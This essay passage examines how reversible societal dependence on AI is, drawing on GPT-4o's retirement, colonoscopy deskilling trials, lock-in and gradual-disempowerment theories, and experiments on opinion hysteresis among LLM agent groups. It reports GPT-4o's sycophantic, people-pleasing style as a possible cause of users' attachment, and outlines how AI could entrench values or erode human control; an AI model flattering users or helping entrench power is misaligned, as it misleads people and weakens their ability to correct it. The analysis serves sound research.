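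On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the decision. It said that it had improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to feedback, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, since free users could no longer choose the model. With ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, it could still mean several hundred thousand people.

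More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o. One user quoted by Mint credited the model with a renewed will to live. Withdrawing a model could harm such a user, even if the developer had a good reason.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months later. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a 23 October shutdown of the earliest version of GPT-4o still available to developers. On 7 October a supporter proposed that the company publish the retired model's weights, without the training data or methods. OpenAI would then not have to keep running the model for the people who want it, but it could never recall the copies.

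In August 2025, OpenAI could restore the old model within a day for the people who depended on it, because it still had a saved copy. But dependence obstructs a rollback when the version people depend on is the faulty one. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o had a reputation for a people-pleasing style, which may have been part of why people became attached to it. A tendency to flatter users could therefore give them a reason to oppose its removal. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days. If it had found the problem after a year, it might have faced a protest like the one in August.

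Even so, the protest only delayed the retirement by about six months. The dependence made the change more unpleasant, and it also affected later models, since OpenAI used the feedback about GPT-4o to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Returning to older weights would not have changed what those users wanted, so they could have kept pushing later training in the same direction.

### What doctors find without the software

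Dependence on AI in general is harder to observe because it shows only when people have to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each performed more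 than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If exposure to AI caused all of it, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 they examined without the software. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed.

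Once the AI software was in place, chance determined whether a patient came on an AI day or a non-AI day. This does not settle the cause of the drop in detection, because the study compares patients from before and after the software was introduced. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower after exposure to AI.

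The researchers could not adjust for factors they had not recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Commenting on the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could affect how much the doctors found. She also finds it unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and trends over time as possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill after exposure to AI.

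A more recent trial also examined what happens after doctors stop using the software. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

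| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. After the software was gone, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

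The Norwegian trial cannot confirm this encouraging possibility because it never measured how well the doctors worked unaided during the period when they were using AI, so they may have had no loss to recover from. The experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. The inexperienced ones were still learning, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived, but they warn that ordinary learning could have affected that result too.

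A full test, like a test for hysteresis, would measure the same doctors' unaided work before, during and after a period of AI use. The Polish study covers the periods before and during AI use, and the Norwegian study covers the periods before and after. Together they are consistent with a skill that weakens while doctors use AI and returns afterwards, but also with AI having no effect on unaided skill.

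### Rolling back and switching off

If doctors do lose skill, a hospital cannot restore it by installing last year's version of the software, because the doctors would still be working with AI. The loss would do little to prevent such a rollback, but it becomes an obstacle when every available version has the same fault and the developer has to shut the model down. People must then work unaided, and they may be worse at it than they were before they had the software.

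Some organisations can easily stop using AI. The endoscopy unit at Zhou's institution tried detection software for three months, found no significant improvement and did not continue. Stopping would be harder for a hospital that had used AI for 20 years and no longer employed anyone who had learned to work without it. A doctor may recover a skill by practising, but once the last people who have it retire, others must rediscover it or learn it from records. No colonoscopy study has run long enough to show whether skills are lost this way.

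People can also come to depend on a certain level of AI ability. Suppose an accounting firm uses AI for a kind of audit that last year's model could not do, and moves its auditors to other work. After a rollback to last year's model, the firm would still have AI, but those audits would go undone. This dependence makes an old clean checkpoint less useful to customers, as well as less profitable for the developer.

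### Switching costs and lock-in

People may still be able to reverse an expensive change if they are willing to pay. If replacing a hospital's AI system would cost $5 million, the hospital will presumably replace it when a better system is worth $6 million. The $5 million is a switching cost. Lock-in is more serious because it means a society's state has become very hard to leave, no matter what people later want.

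Some cases fall between easy reversal and lock-in. Suppose 100 news sites publish large amounts of AI-written text, and each earns $5 million a year while they all do it. Each would earn $8 million if they all stopped, but a site that stopped alone would earn only $2 million. Every site would prefer that they all stop, but none will stop alone. They could still stop together through an agreement or a law, so this would become lock-in only if the sites could no longer make agreements and the government could no longer pass and enforce laws.

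Feedbacks can keep a society in a bad state. Rocha and colleagues describe poverty traps, in which low income, poor education or disease keeps people poor despite efforts to help them. In small-scale fisheries, poverty can lead to overfishing. As the catch declines, people turn to more destructive methods such as dynamite, which depletes the fishery further. Reversing the event that first made a village poor would not stop this cycle.

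### How AI might make a society harder to change

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do almost any intellectual work would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values for millions of years or longer and to run institutions that faithfully pursue them. Past regimes could not do this because rulers died, their successors disagreed about what they had wanted, and officials became disloyal.

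Part of the argument rests on ordinary methods for protecting digital files. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, each with a 1% chance of damage in a year, and repairs any damaged copy each year to match the majority. This repair fails only if at least two copies are damaged in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, the chance that three or more are damaged is about 1 in 100,000. These figures assume that the copies fail independently.

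A stored mind could do more than a stored text, since later officials could ask it how to apply the original values to unforeseen situations. If a working copy gradually changed its views, the institution could replace it with a fresh one. Rollback, which lets a developer remove a bad disposition, would therefore also let a regime remove any sign of reform from the AI systems that serve it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman support this with reasoning about technology, not experiments. They argue that such a lock-in would be feasible, which leaves open how likely it is. It would require AI that reliably pursues its builders' intended goals, and the many failed attempts to remove unwanted dispositions are a reason to doubt that anyone can build such AI yet. It would also require an institution that no rival could overthrow, because competition between several remaining powers could break up an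 order that each had hoped to make permanent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how lock-in could happen gradually, without such an institution or a sudden seizure of power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, these systems can run with less human participation and have less reason to respond to what people want. The systems also affect one another. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI could use that money to influence laws, which could then favour further automation.

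The evidence here is mostly historical and conceptual. One comparison is with states funded largely by oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their citizens because they rely less on taxing them. The comparison is useful, but these states vary considerably, so oil revenue alone does not determine how a government treats people.

A stronger objection is that people could own the AI systems and instruct them to act on their behalf. A shareholder who stops working still receives a share of the company's profits, and voters could use AI advisers to notice a loss of influence early and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition puts organisations that keep people in charge at a disadvantage. A company that does so may lose to one that does not, and a government may fear losing to its rivals for the same reason. The strength of this pressure is an open question,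 and the theory does not identify a point after which people could no longer regain control.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, is about how beliefs become locked in. A model learns what people believe from their writing and repeats it to them. People who treat the model's answers as independent evidence in effect count the same evidence several times, so they become more confident. The next model then learns from what they write.

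Suppose someone has evidence that moves a claim from even odds to 3 to 2, or 60% likely. A model trained on that person's writing repeats the same evidence. If the person mistakes it for new evidence of equal strength, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. After another repetition, they become 27 to 8, or 77%. The person has learned nothing new and may be wrong about the claim.

Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this loop, simulated it with language models, and analysed records of real conversations with ChatGPT. In the records, the variety of ideas fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions of its GPT models, and stayed lower. This is the most direct evidence that any of these three theories offers, but it does not establish lock-in. The people using ChatGPT may have changed at the same time, and a narrower range of conversation does not mean that people's beliefs have narrowed.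 The records also do not show whether the variety would return if OpenAI restored the earlier version. If it returned at once, most of the effect probably lay in the model, and if it did not, some of the effect had probably moved to the users.

### Groups of AI agents that stay where they were pushed

Researchers can run that kind of test on groups of AI agents by adding an influence, removing it and observing the effect. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did so in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Gemini and GPT-5 mini, and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on topics from immigration policy to cats versus dogs. A typical group had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked which of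 the two opposing opinions it supported. Agents kept no memory of earlier steps, and no weights changed.

Let m measure the balance of opinion in the group, so that m is 1 if everyone holds opinion A, −1 if everyone holds opinion B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. The researchers found that the probability of an agent choosing A nearly always followed

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference, which is positive if it favours A. A group can remain stuck on the opinion its model does not favour if β is above 1 and h is small enough.

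For example, when β = 2, the paper's formulas put the limit for h at about 0.27. An agent with h = 0.1 that sees an evenly split group chooses A about 60% of the time. But if nearly all the agents start with B, the group settles with about 48 of its 50 agents on B and can stay there for a very long time. With h = 0.3, an agent that sees an even split chooses A about 77% of the time, and a group that starts with B returns to A. A modest difference in h therefore determines whether the bad state can last, as a modest difference in the loss rate does in the lake equation.

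The researchers then tested whether a temporary influence could have a lasting effect. Groups running on Gemma 3 27B normally came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The researchers added 35 stubborn agents that always supported the second view to a group of 50. The group switched to that view and kept it after the stubborn agents had gone. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the researchers added 225 stubborn agents, but the group went back to renewable energy once they left because the model's own preference was too strong for the other opinion to hold.

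De Marzo and colleagues also varied the number of stubborn agents in stages, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. With the same number present, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had influenced it before. This is hysteresis in the ecological sense. Most studies of training have not included a full cycle like this.

The researchers let the group adjust for only 50 update steps at each stage. If a step means one agent answering once, each of the 50 agents would have answered about once per stage on average, and part of the gap between the two paths could be ordinary delay. Delay is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in a separate test the researchers started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and the theory correctly predicted which groups would stay there.

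The researchers calculated that groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for the OpenAI one. In some cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it. The 35 agents in the main example made up about 41% of the group while they were there.

The paper calls these stuck groups misaligned, meaning only that they hold the opposite of the view they would have reached from an even split. The term sounds more alarming than it should, since it would also cover a group of agents that settles on dogs when its model has a slight bias toward cats.

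The result still matters for premise 3, because reloading earlier weights would not help. The weights never changed, so a restored copy given the same majority would produce the same answers. An experimenter who runs all the agents could fix the problem at once by restarting the group from an even split, since they can save and restore the whole group's state as well as the weights. No one could do that if the agents belonged to thousands of different owners, and agents already interact outside laboratories, for example on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

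In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that reversing a change in a group's convention can be much harder than causing it. Their agents met in pairs and tried to choose the same word from a list, while a committed minority always chose a particular word. For agents using a DeepSeek model, a theoretical model fitted to large groups estimates that replacing one word with another would take a committed group of 3%, and changing back would take more than 63%. For another pair of words, the group switched in one direction on its own, but no committed group of any size could force it to switch back.

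This asymmetry comes partly from the model's bias toward some words over others, so it is not quite the same as hysteresis. Flint and colleagues also found that a group that would not switch directly from one word to another could sometimes do so through a third. So a change that looks irreversible may only be irreversible by the direct route, as with an "irreversible" lake.

Neither experiment shows that human societies would behave like this. People remember why they held their earlier view, talk mostly to people they know, and can have reasons for disagreeing with a majority. They also have interests at stake, unlike an agent choosing between two phrases. But human groups can tip in a similar way. Flint and colleagues cite a laboratory game in which a committed minority of 25% was enough to change a convention among human players. Estimates of the minority needed for real social change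 range from 0.3% to 40%, which is too wide to predict much about any particular society.

### Whether irreversible adoption supports any particular policy

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI and economics, has objected to giving this kind of irreversibility much weight. He accepts that societies probably could not withdraw AI after adopting it widely, but points out that they could not easily withdraw electricity or the internet either. Most useful technologies are hard to abandon because people build so much on them. Every decision is also irreversible in the trivial sense that nobody can go back and make it differently. So the irreversibility of wide adoption does little, by itself, to support one AI policy over another.

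This seems right, because an argument against AI that applies equally well to electricity leaves out what is supposed to be bad about AI. Permanence is welcome if the change is good, and few people regret that they can't easily return to a world without vaccines. Justifying a particular policy requires saying what harm would persist, how likely it is, and what would be lost through delay or restriction.

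Barnett's point also supports the case for rollback, because a society can keep a technology and still remove a bad version of it. Countries took the lead out of petrol without giving up cars. Hospitals could be permanently dependent on AI and still replace a faulty model with an older one, as long as a suitable one exists. The permanence of AI in general therefore doesn't show that a particular disposition is permanent.

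The objection has less force against the specific theories of lock-in, because they don't rest on irreversibility alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken people's ability to correct bad decisions, including decisions about AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it could make one set of values unusually durable. Many institutions depend on electricity, but they can't delegate policy choices or the interpretation of their founders' wishes to it, as they could to AI. These differences could justify treating AI differently if the mechanisms work as described, which is still unsettled.

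### How well the lake comparison fits a society

The comparison with lakes fits changes in people and institutions better than it fits changes in weights. Nobody has a saved copy of a profession's skills, a company's staff or a country's habits of government, so repair has to start from the present condition, as it does in a murky lake. Losses and new habits can also persist after the model is gone, as phosphorus does in a lake's sediment, and they may fade only slowly.

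But persistence does not establish that there is a second stable state, and neither did Shagawa Lake's slow recovery. The retirement of GPT-4o and the Norwegian trial suggest that some dependence is fairly reversible, but both involve at most a few years of use, and neither tested whether an entire institution could return to its old way of working. The clearest example of hysteresis comes from groups of AI agents, which operate in much simpler conditions than any human society.

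People, unlike a lake, can also see a problem coming and agree to act. A medical school could require students to practise without AI, and a government could keep staff who can do essential work by hand. Nothing in the lake equation corresponds to such measures, though they may fail and competition may discourage them.

The comparison is also weak on measurement. Danish authorities could set a target for the country's phosphorus load because they could measure it. There is no agreed measure of a society's dependence on AI, and no estimate of how much dependence would make a society unable to stop using it.
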